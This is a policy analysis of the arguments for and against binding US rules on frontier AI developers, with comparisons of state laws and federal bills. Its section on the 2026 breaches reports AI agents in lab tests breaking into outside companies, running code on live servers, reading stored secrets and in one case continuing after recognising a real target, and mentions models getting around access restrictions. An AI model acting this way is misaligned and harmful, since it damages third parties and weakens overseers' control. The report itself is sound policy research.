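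Wagener's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't measure the effect of preemption. His table uses the budget office's forecast for the case where state laws survive, and adds Penn Wharton's whole 1.5% to that forecast for the case where Congress overrides them. This credits preemption with everything AI adds to the economy, which would be right only if state laws cancelled out all of AI's benefits for a decade. In his text, Wagener claims only that without preemption adoption "would likely slow significantly".

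Penn Wharton's researchers looked at how many tasks AI could automate in 784 occupations and how quickly people had adopted earlier technologies such as the commercial web. They did not study preemption. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, they thought it premature to project AI's effect on the federal budget, but estimated that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. CCIA expects a larger fiscal benefit from preemption alone than Penn Wharton, the source of its growth figure, expects from AI as a whole, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because deficits depend on spending as well as revenue.

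CCIA also makes two different assumptions about how much preemption would do. For federal contracts, it assumes preemption would raise AI adoption by 20%. According to CCIA's research, workers who use AI are 15% more productive, so a 20% rise in adoption would make contractors 3% more productive. On $1.3 trillion in contracts, that is $39 billion. If CCIA had used the same 20% for the whole economy, its tax revenue estimate would have fallen from $561 billion to between $94 billion and $112 billion, depending on whether Penn Wharton's projection describes a country with or without preemption. That range is still a guess, since CCIA offers no evidence for the 20%.

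Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion. The contract savings were higher then, at $65 billion, and the tax revenue much lower, at $204 billion. The total later more than doubled because Wagener changed his method and his growth forecast, without any new measurement of what state laws cost.

The tax step has another weakness. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a Yale team's model in which slow AI growth barely changes federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth adds $216 billion. In CCIA's figures, AI raises GDP by only about 0.75% by that year, which looks more like the slow case.

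A patchwork of state laws can still impose costs. A company that sells hiring software in 50 states may well face conflicting rules, and CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. But these laws cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to workplace surveillance, while the FRONTIER Act, as Broadband Breakfast notes, covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Even a sound estimate of what all state AI laws cost would therefore be little help in estimating the cost of regulating a few frontier developers.

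Other industry estimates have the same limitation. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law dealt mainly with algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado has since replaced it, so the projection will probably never be tested. ACT (2025), a trade group for app developers, cites a study funded by the European Union in which compliance made up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. A cost that large could ruin a small company. The percentage would be far lower for a frontier developer, because a safety plan for a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost much less than $170 million to write.

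### A measured case: Europe's privacy law

There is better evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened to mobile apps after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. It tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019.

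About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47.2%. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate the long-run effects, and found that the benefit consumers get from apps beyond what they pay fell by 32% and total use fell by 30.6%. Apps became less intrusive, though partly because of a trend that had started before the law. The researchers did not put a value on the added privacy, so their estimates leave out that benefit.

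In their explanation, a developer forecasts an app's revenue, *r*, and builds the app if *r* exceeds the cost of development, *C*₀. GDPR raised that cost to *C*₁ and reduced expected revenue by Δ, partly by restricting targeted advertising. After GDPR, an app was worth building only if *r* − Δ was greater than *C*₁.

Under the EU's data protection law, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, according to NBER's summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, and some with modest prospects turn into hits, so the law removed more than just the least valuable apps.

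A survey of 650 German app developers supports this account. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The study's main weakness is that it had few unaffected apps for comparison, because GDPR applied to any company handling Europeans' data, wherever it was based. Some of the change may therefore have had other causes.

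The study is a serious warning about rules that apply to everyone, but there are good reasons to expect a different result from a rule for frontier developers. GDPR hurt developers who could barely justify building an app. Frontier laws usually exempt such companies through computing and revenue thresholds, and a company above both is unlikely to abandon a model because it has to write a safety plan. GDPR also reduced what apps could earn, whereas a disclosure law doesn't limit what a developer can charge.

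The comparison is less reassuring in two respects. Training gets cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will gradually cover smaller companies unless lawmakers raise it. Regulation can also disrupt a market more easily when there are only a handful of suppliers. Few people notice if a regulator delays one app out of millions, but delaying a single frontier model could hold up thousands of businesses that build their products on it.

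### Do regulators know enough?

Many light-touch scholars would object to detailed rules even if compliance were cheap. They argue that the technology changes every few months, companies understand it better than officials do, and statutes are hard to amend, so an early mistake may last for years. Adam Thierer, while at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, popularised the term "permissionless innovation" for the alternative, in which people are free to try new technologies by default and government deals with problems as they appear. Rinehart's sandboxes put this into practice by letting officials learn from small experiments before they write general rules.

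The short history of AI regulation gives the argument some support. Legislators were still using Biden's stopgap threshold of 10^26 operations three years later. Colorado's legislators corrected their mistake by replacing the 2024 law, but companies had already spent time preparing for the old rules.

Officials' ignorance is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements but a much weaker reason to avoid disclosure. Under a law such as SB 53, the company writes its own safety framework, so the state doesn't need to know the best way to test a model. Incident reports would also give officials information they can't easily get now. Sacks told Fox Business that there is "very little evidence" for an imminent catastrophe and added, "We're open to evidence," but much of that evidence is inside the companies.

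The government sometimes knows more than companies do. The Fox News piece points out that preventing the most serious risks takes expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. For example, a software company has no good way to tell whether its model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerously accurate without help from officials who have access to secret material.

Waiting also works only for harms that a country can survive and learn from. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, regulators can respond after the first complaints. They may not get a second chance if a model helps someone release a pathogen. How much this matters depends on how likely such an event is, which the two sides disagree about more than anything else. Sacks talks of a "moral panic", yet in the same interview he described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

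### Does existing law already reach the harms?

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, denies that the light-touch approach would leave AI companies above the law. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026), he defends the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which would override some state AI laws but keep laws that apply to everyone. Someone who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners would still be guilty of fraud. A person injured by a carelessly designed product could still sue under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause.

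Chilson objects to a newer kind of state law that makes developers responsible for what other people do with their models. He fears that such laws would "redirect enforcement away from bad actors and toward deep pockets". This concern is reasonable, because suing a famous company is easier than finding an anonymous scammer but may not stop the scammer.

Another advantage of general law is that legislators don't have to foresee the technology. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care given what it knew at the time. That test can apply to future models as well as current ones, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong.

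This argument is strong for ordinary harms but much weaker for catastrophic risk. Tort law provides compensation only after an injury, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A developer whose model might cause $5 trillion of damage has little reason to care about losses beyond its assets and insurance. The Fox News piece opposes a patchwork, as Chilson does, but similarly objects to leaving states to impose liability after the fact, on the grounds that national security "requires prevention, not punishment".

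The line between developers and bad actors is also less clear than it was. When an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer's own system did the damage. Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI for negligence under existing law. But criminal law usually depends on a person's intent, so it is harder to apply when software selected the target.

Disclosure and tort law can work together. If a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, an injured person can much more easily show that the company was careless.

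### Would rules protect the largest companies?

A company with a large legal department can comply with a new regulation more easily than one with ten employees. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that would drive smaller competitors out of business, and may help write them. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own benefit. Sacks has accused Anthropic of attempting it, and his remark about not needing permission to slow down reflects the same suspicion of companies that ask to be regulated.

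The GDPR study offers some support. Apps launched after the law took effect had more users on average than those launched before it, as one would expect if higher costs had kept smaller apps out. A licensing system for AI could have the same effect. Established developers would have the staff and government contacts to get through a long approval process, while a new company would be spending its investors' money with no product to sell.

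Thresholds solve much of this problem for disclosure laws because they exempt most start-ups. The companies that the rules are said to favour bear the heaviest duties. The problem is harder to solve for audit requirements, because a new company that crossed the revenue threshold would have to find and pay a licensed auditor, and there might be few at first.

Regulatory capture can also happen without a statute, and informal arrangements may make it easier. Smaller developers had no say in the unpublished framework for the June 2026 order or in the September accord, but they could at least have read a bill and testified against it.

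### Could government abuse the power to block a model?

Officials who can stop a company from releasing a model can also use that power to punish a critic, reward a friend or influence what the model tells its users. They may act on secret evidence, and courts are often reluctant to second-guess the government on national security. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute raised part of this concern when he objected to the June order's classified test.

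For example, on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed that order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The ban applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models three days after releasing them.

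Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the order as the first known use of export controls in this way. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after agreeing to add safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests.

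The government may have been right. Anthropic did strengthen its safeguards, and a real flaw in a model with strong hacking skills could justify quick action. But outsiders can't tell because they haven't seen the evidence, which is what critics of blocking powers fear. The government can also put pressure on developers in other ways. An order issued with the AI Action Plan requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral, which leaves officials to decide what counts as neutral. CCIA has also criticised a September 2026 federal appeals court ruling, in a case between Anthropic and the Department of War, for widening the range of conduct that can make a contractor a "supply chain risk".

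Critics of the light-touch approach reply that all this happened without any statute on frontier models. An administration that favours a light touch used powers designed to control the export of sensitive goods to take two of the world's most capable models off the market in an evening. Refusing to pass a frontier law would leave those powers unchanged. A well-drafted statute could limit them by requiring a written finding, an expiry date for any order and a quick hearing for the company before a judge.

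A badly drafted statute would give officials another power they could abuse. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders carry some of this risk because they need only a preliminary determination. A company that lost its main product for three weeks under such an order could lose its customers even if it later won its case. The fear of abuse is therefore a good argument for narrow emergency powers with strong safeguards, and perhaps for no emergency powers at all. It is a weak argument against requiring developers to publish a safety plan or report an incident, because neither requirement lets an official shut anything down.

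## What is the case for binding external rules?

Most arguments for binding external rules would apply even to a careful AI developer. They hold that competitors put pressure on the developer, that its mistakes could harm people outside the company, and that those people can find out little beforehand and recover little afterwards.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) set out much of the case three months before Biden's executive order. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not have to endorse every claim. The paper argues that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate because a model can have dangerous abilities that its developer neither expected nor detected, and users can get around its safeguards after release. Criminals and hostile governments can also gain a model's abilities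 once someone has copied, imitated or stolen it. Earlier that year, Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but expected it to fall short. They proposed safety standards and reporting to government, with penalties or licences to make companies comply. A footnote mentions 10^26 operations, the figure Biden's order later used, as a possible threshold. But they warned that premature rules could lock in mistakes, and that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

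That paper was mostly about what future models might do. By late 2026, supporters of regulation could point to things that models had done.

### Competition between careful companies

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release rival models, and each must decide whether to spend a few months on safety tests. The numbers stand for whatever the companies value, such as profit, with A's result first.

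| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A skips tests | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. A does better by skipping in either case, and B is in the same position. So both skip and get 1, although each would get 3 if both tested. Promising each other to test doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

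Suppose that a regulator imposes a penalty, *p*, on any company that skips the tests. Skipping is then worth 5 − *p* against a rival that tests and 1 − *p* against a rival that doesn't. If *p* is greater than 2, testing is better in both cases, so both companies test, get 3 each and pay no penalty. A penalty between 1 and 2 is too small to make both companies test, because each would still gain by skipping if its rival tested. The likely result is that one company runs the tests and the other skips them and pays the penalty.

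The penalty's effect also depends on how likely it is to be imposed. If the regulator catches only one skipped test in four, the fine has to exceed 8 to have the same effect. An effective penalty leaves both companies better off than no penalty, so a developer can sincerely want regulation and not ask for it only to hurt smaller rivals, as David Sacks suspects.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a race against an opponent. They responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices.

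*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game for two companies. In each round, safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. Unsafe development earns more in every round, whatever the other company does, but each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses all its winnings at the end. A careless company in this game endangers only itself, while a real developer could also endanger other people, so it might have even less reason to hold back. But the risk of losing customers or engineers may restrain a real developer, and players in an experiment don't face that risk.

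The numbers in the table are assumptions too. Testing sometimes pays for itself, because a developer that finds an embarrassing fault before release keeps customers it would otherwise have lost. All the leading developers do some testing without a federal law requiring it. The competition argument is about further tests that would make the public safer but cost the developer more than they bring in.

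Companies also face this choice more than once. If each can see whether the other has tested, and each would stop testing for good once the other cheated, then a company that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation can survive without a law as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. This is a serious objection, but it depends on companies being able to see each other's tests, and it is much weaker if they expect the current round to settle everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly a winner-take-all contest, in which all companies invest less in safety than they would like and end up in much the same relative positions. The developers that made their pledges to pause conditional on what rivals did behaved much as this account predicts.

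Developers beyond the reach of American law are a harder problem. Suppose the penalty applies to A but not to B. A tests and gets 0, while B skips and gets 5, so the rule has made A worse off and B better off than if there had been no rule. This is a simple version of the China argument, and the strength of both depends on how much time the duty takes. American law can reach a foreign company that wants to sell in the United States, but it can do little about one that doesn't, or about a model whose weights anyone can download.

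A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general system and the specialist firms that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety minimum for the specialists alone can make the final products less safe than they would be with no regulation. A minimum for the general developer alone made them slightly safer in all three fields modeled. This supports putting duties on frontier developers, but a weak rule is not always better than none.

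### Harm to people outside the company

A customer who thinks a model is unsafe can buy a different one, but a patient whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model or heard of its developer. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, and they expect a company to spend too little on preventing harm when it doesn't bear the cost. Anderljung and colleagues gave this as a reason for putting guardrails on AI development.

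*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Customers can punish a company by leaving, which adds to whatever pressure the law puts on it, but bystanders can't. Trout therefore expects market pressure to be weakest for catastrophes that hurt bystanders.

But outsiders also benefit from AI. If a model helps find a new drug, the patients gain far more than the developer earns from them, and a rule that delays the model delays the drug. The externality argument gives a reason to think developers will be too careless, but it doesn't prove that any particular rule would prevent more harm than it causes.

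### The breaches of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several outside companies learned that they had been part of an AI test.

Hugging Face announced in mid-July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its own models had done so during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face had already begun to contain them when OpenAI's staff contacted it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

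OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, beginning in April. In the most serious case, they accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious code from a Claude model ran on 15 real systems.

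Meta followed on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model breached one company and, according to The Information, changed something in that company's internal system. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and that Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal found out.

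These incidents are good evidence that leading developers had weaker controls than they thought. Anthropic went about three months without noticing that its models had reached real systems. OpenAI did not act on warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents going online without permission, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

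The same outside contractor, an Israeli company called Irregular, ran the tests in which the Anthropic, Meta and Google models escaped. This complicates the case for compulsory outside testing, because a law that required more tests without requiring testers to run them securely might have led to more breaches.

None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. Several statutes and bills define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, and nothing that the four companies disclosed comes close to that. The companies had asked their models to hack something, and OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that normally protect the public. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of its breach, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things",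 according to Fortune (2026). Irregular said that the Meta incident involved no "sophisticated cyber action", though OpenAI's incident did.

The models also behaved differently once they got out. Google says Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real, and so did the newest of Anthropic's three models. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, identified its target as real and continued.

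The breaches are evidence that a developer can't always contain a dangerous model while testing it. Estimating a probability of mass death also requires assumptions about what later models will be able to do and whether anyone could stop them in time, which a handful of hacking incidents can't justify.

### What only the developer knows

The breaches are better evidence for the information argument. A developer keeps the records of what its models do, chooses most of the tests and decides which results matter. Customers, courts and legislators mostly know only what the developer tells them. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulators who lack information will regulate the wrong things or write ineffective rules, and they wanted reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection.

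Hugging Face caught its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing, and they would probably never have known if Anthropic hadn't searched its own files. A company that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords or sue over it.

Anthropic published its findings six days after it made them. Google learned of its incidents from Irregular in late July and said nothing in public for about seven weeks. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google made sure the three companies knew but saw no need for public disclosure because its model had not damaged them. That view is defensible, but the decision was left to Google while members of Congress were arguing about whether developers could control their models. Under a binding duty to report, the law would determine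 which incidents count.

Outside reviews have a similar limit when the developer commissions them, because the developer decides what they cover. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to examine the Hugging Face breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That excluded the warnings in May and June, as well as the events of 19 July, when the agents were exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. The public knows about all this because OpenAI disclosed it in its own report, and the company deserves credit for that.

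Officials already have some power to demand answers. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the breach, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. But an official has to suspect that something has happened before sending a subpoena, and in this case OpenAI had announced the breach a month earlier.

Reporting also has risks. A government file on a model's weaknesses would be valuable to an attacker, and officials who don't understand the information they receive may end up relying on the industry to explain it. Anderljung and colleagues raised both problems, which are reasons for the government to collect less information, guard it well and hire people who can understand it.

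### Can the threat of lawsuits do the job?

Under tort law, a company pays only after an injury, and never more than it has. The second limit can weaken a developer's reason to be careful.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $5 billion. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would leave society $4 billion better off on average. But if the developer can pay only $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $0.5 billion. It declines the precaution because it would be spending $1 billion to save $0.5 billion. If the disaster then happens, the victims recover only a tenth of their losses.

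Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. In the example, the developer would take the precaution only if it had more than $100 billion to lose. If victims had only a 50% chance of winning in court, that threshold would rise to $200 billion.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes a report in which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. With the same 1% chance, the expected harm is $1 billion, which is what the precaution costs, so on average society gains nothing by taking it. The liability argument is therefore strongest for the largest disasters, for which there is the least evidence.

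Insurance might solve the problem. An insurer that had to cover the full $500 billion would charge the developer in the example at least $5 billion, but very little once the developer had taken the precaution. Spending $1 billion on the precaution would then save the developer about $4 billion net. Insurers can also inspect a company and refuse to cover it until it improves. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, which economists call moral hazard.

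Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company but says it did not fund the research, thinks insurance could make frontier developers safer on balance, but that this won't happen by itself. Trout wants a law that would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer they own together, and would bar each of them from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Such a law would be a binding external rule, so anyone who makes this version of the insurance reply concedes a good deal to supporters of such rules.

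No insurer today sells the cover that such a law would require. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models up to a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is one ten-thousandth of the harm in the example. The head of another AI insurer says that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

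Insurers have meanwhile been excluding AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states by mid-2026. It adds that most AI accidents would not be catastrophic and that many of the losses from them may still be insurable. Some people in the industry want the federal government to guarantee the largest claims. That would help victims, but a developer that expected taxpayers to cover its losses would have even less reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution.

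Reputation is a serious reply to this argument, because a developer whose model caused a disaster would lose customers, staff and investors as well as lawsuits. It therefore risks the value of the whole business, not only the cash it could pay in damages. Anthropic's share offering could be the largest ever, according to Bloomberg Law, and its owners may well have more than $100 billion to lose. In that case they would pay for the precaution in the example. They might not pay for one that cost $4 billion, even though it would be worth taking to society because the expected harm is $5 billion. The company would need over $400 billion at stake before that precaution made commercial sense.

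The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged public trust in the whole nuclear industry. Trout expects an AI disaster to do the same to the AI industry, which would mean that a careless developer bears only part of the damage to reputation and its careful rivals bear the rest. Small incidents don't seem to frighten investors much. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that models had been getting around restrictions on their access, yet investors reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer.

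*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also draws on nuclear power, where accidents are rare but can be enormous, to argue that liability should come with requirements for how a company governs itself. Such requirements apply before an accident, so they can help prevent it.

### Who has the right to decide?

Even a rich, careful and well-informed developer can be challenged as the sole judge of its own releases, because releasing a powerful model may expose millions of people to a danger they haven't agreed to. The company's directors answer to its shareholders, and the people in danger can't vote them out. Anderljung and colleagues point out that governments already require permission for high-risk work in air travel, power generation and drug manufacturing.

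Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said on 19 November 2026, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." The quotation appears in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced a planned bill, the SAFE AI Act, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs's Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, made the more modest argument that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

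Jacobs exaggerates a little, since regulators in many fields borrow standards that the industry wrote. A better objection is that voters elected a president who favours light regulation, and that Congress has chosen not to pass a frontier law. If elections make a decision legitimate, leaving safety to the companies may be legitimate too. But Congress has hardly made a choice. None of the main bills has reached the floor, and the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously.

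A decision is not legitimate just because an official made it. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models, for example, rested on evidence the public has never seen.

The argument from authority also requires stronger rules than the information argument does. Someone who mainly worries about secrecy can be satisfied with a duty to publish safety plans and report incidents. But the company would still decide whether to release a model, so anyone who thinks that decision belongs to the public has to want an official who can block a release.

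## What would disclosure, audit and incident-reporting laws require?

Three states have passed laws to make developers reveal what they know about their models' dangers. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copy much of its wording. The two main federal proposals are the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July, and the SAFE AI Act, which exists only as an outline dated 19 November.

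| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act as introduced | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | In House committees | Text still being drafted |
| Who carries the heaviest duties | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Above 10^26 operations; over three years, more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending | Frontier developers; threshold not announced |
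| Safety framework | Developer decides its content, within set topics | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California | Government sets minimum requirements | Required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | Reporting required; deadline not announced |
| Is loss of control enough? | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Yes | Not announced |
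| Outside check | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Yearly audit | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Yes; details not announced |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not announced |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | Civil penalties; amount not announced |

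The last column has gaps because the sponsors' announcement, published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, gives aims but almost no numbers. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, the third sponsor, said the group was still seeking comments on the text.

The FRONTIER Act also differs from the discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor every six months. It set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and its main duties would have expired after three years. The FRONTIER Act keeps the daily fine, drops the expiry date, and limits the six-monthly check to the very largest developers.

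### Which companies the laws cover

The three state laws define frontier developers by a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and large frontier developers by an additional threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also have a safety framework.

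The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The lowest again depends only on computing power. A company reaches the second if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then have a framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the government. A company reaches the top tier above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, and must also hire a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in this tier. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, wants to spare "startups and innovators", according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

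Over time, a computing threshold will cover smaller companies. It will also miss some dangerous models, because better training methods will let developers build them with less computing. The FRONTIER Act deals with only the first problem, by letting a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds but not lower them. California's legislators acknowledged the second problem in SB 53, where they wrote that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

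A company's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply, but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that had raised $10 billion from investors and trained a very capable model, but sold nothing, would not need a safety framework under any of the three state laws. It would not need one under the FRONTIER Act either, because the bill requires revenue as well as spending. A laboratory earning $20 million a year would meet the bill's lower revenue threshold, because it would earn $60 million over three years.

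A third approach is to regulate the company rather than the model, once its spending on AI passes a certain level. Many of the dangers come from how a developer operates, such as how well it protects its weights and what it lets its agents do internally, rather than from how any one model was trained. The FRONTIER Act's spending test partly takes this approach. But spending is also an imperfect measure, because a company can copy some of a rival's capabilities for little money through distillation. Using computing power to decide who must report incidents, and spending to decide who needs an audit, seems better than relying on either alone. For this combination to keep working, the Under Secretary would need the power to lower the thresholds, and spending alone would have to be enough to trigger the audit.

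### What the safety framework must contain

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics. The developer must explain:

- which capabilities it would treat as potentially catastrophic, and how it tests for them;
- what it does to reduce the risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
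- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and guards against models that evade oversight during internal use.

The remaining topics are national and international standards, updates to the framework, and the internal management needed to carry it out. New York and Illinois use almost the same list.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which makes the framework legally binding. According to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking a commitment in it. But SB 53 does not set a standard for the framework's quality, so a developer could set a very high danger threshold, stay below it and still comply.

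Under these laws, a developer writes most of the rules that bind it, and it could also weaken them later. All three state laws let a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could still drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it would have to do so publicly.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce that freedom. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, then review them every year. Under the bill's own list of topics, developers must describe how they review "such mitigation", but the list, unlike the state laws, has no separate item on applying mitigations. The omission is probably a drafting slip, since the bill defines a framework as a plan to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risk.

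### What developers publish at release

All three state laws require a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The report must cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part. They can put all this in the system card, the technical document many of them already publish with a new model.

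A developer can publish the report at the moment of release, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. The FRONTIER Act has the same timing. It also lets a developer postpone publication when it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, provided the Under Secretary gets the report.

Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they redacted and why, and keep the full version for five years. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would also receive an unredacted copy, so at least one outsider could judge whether a company had redacted too much.

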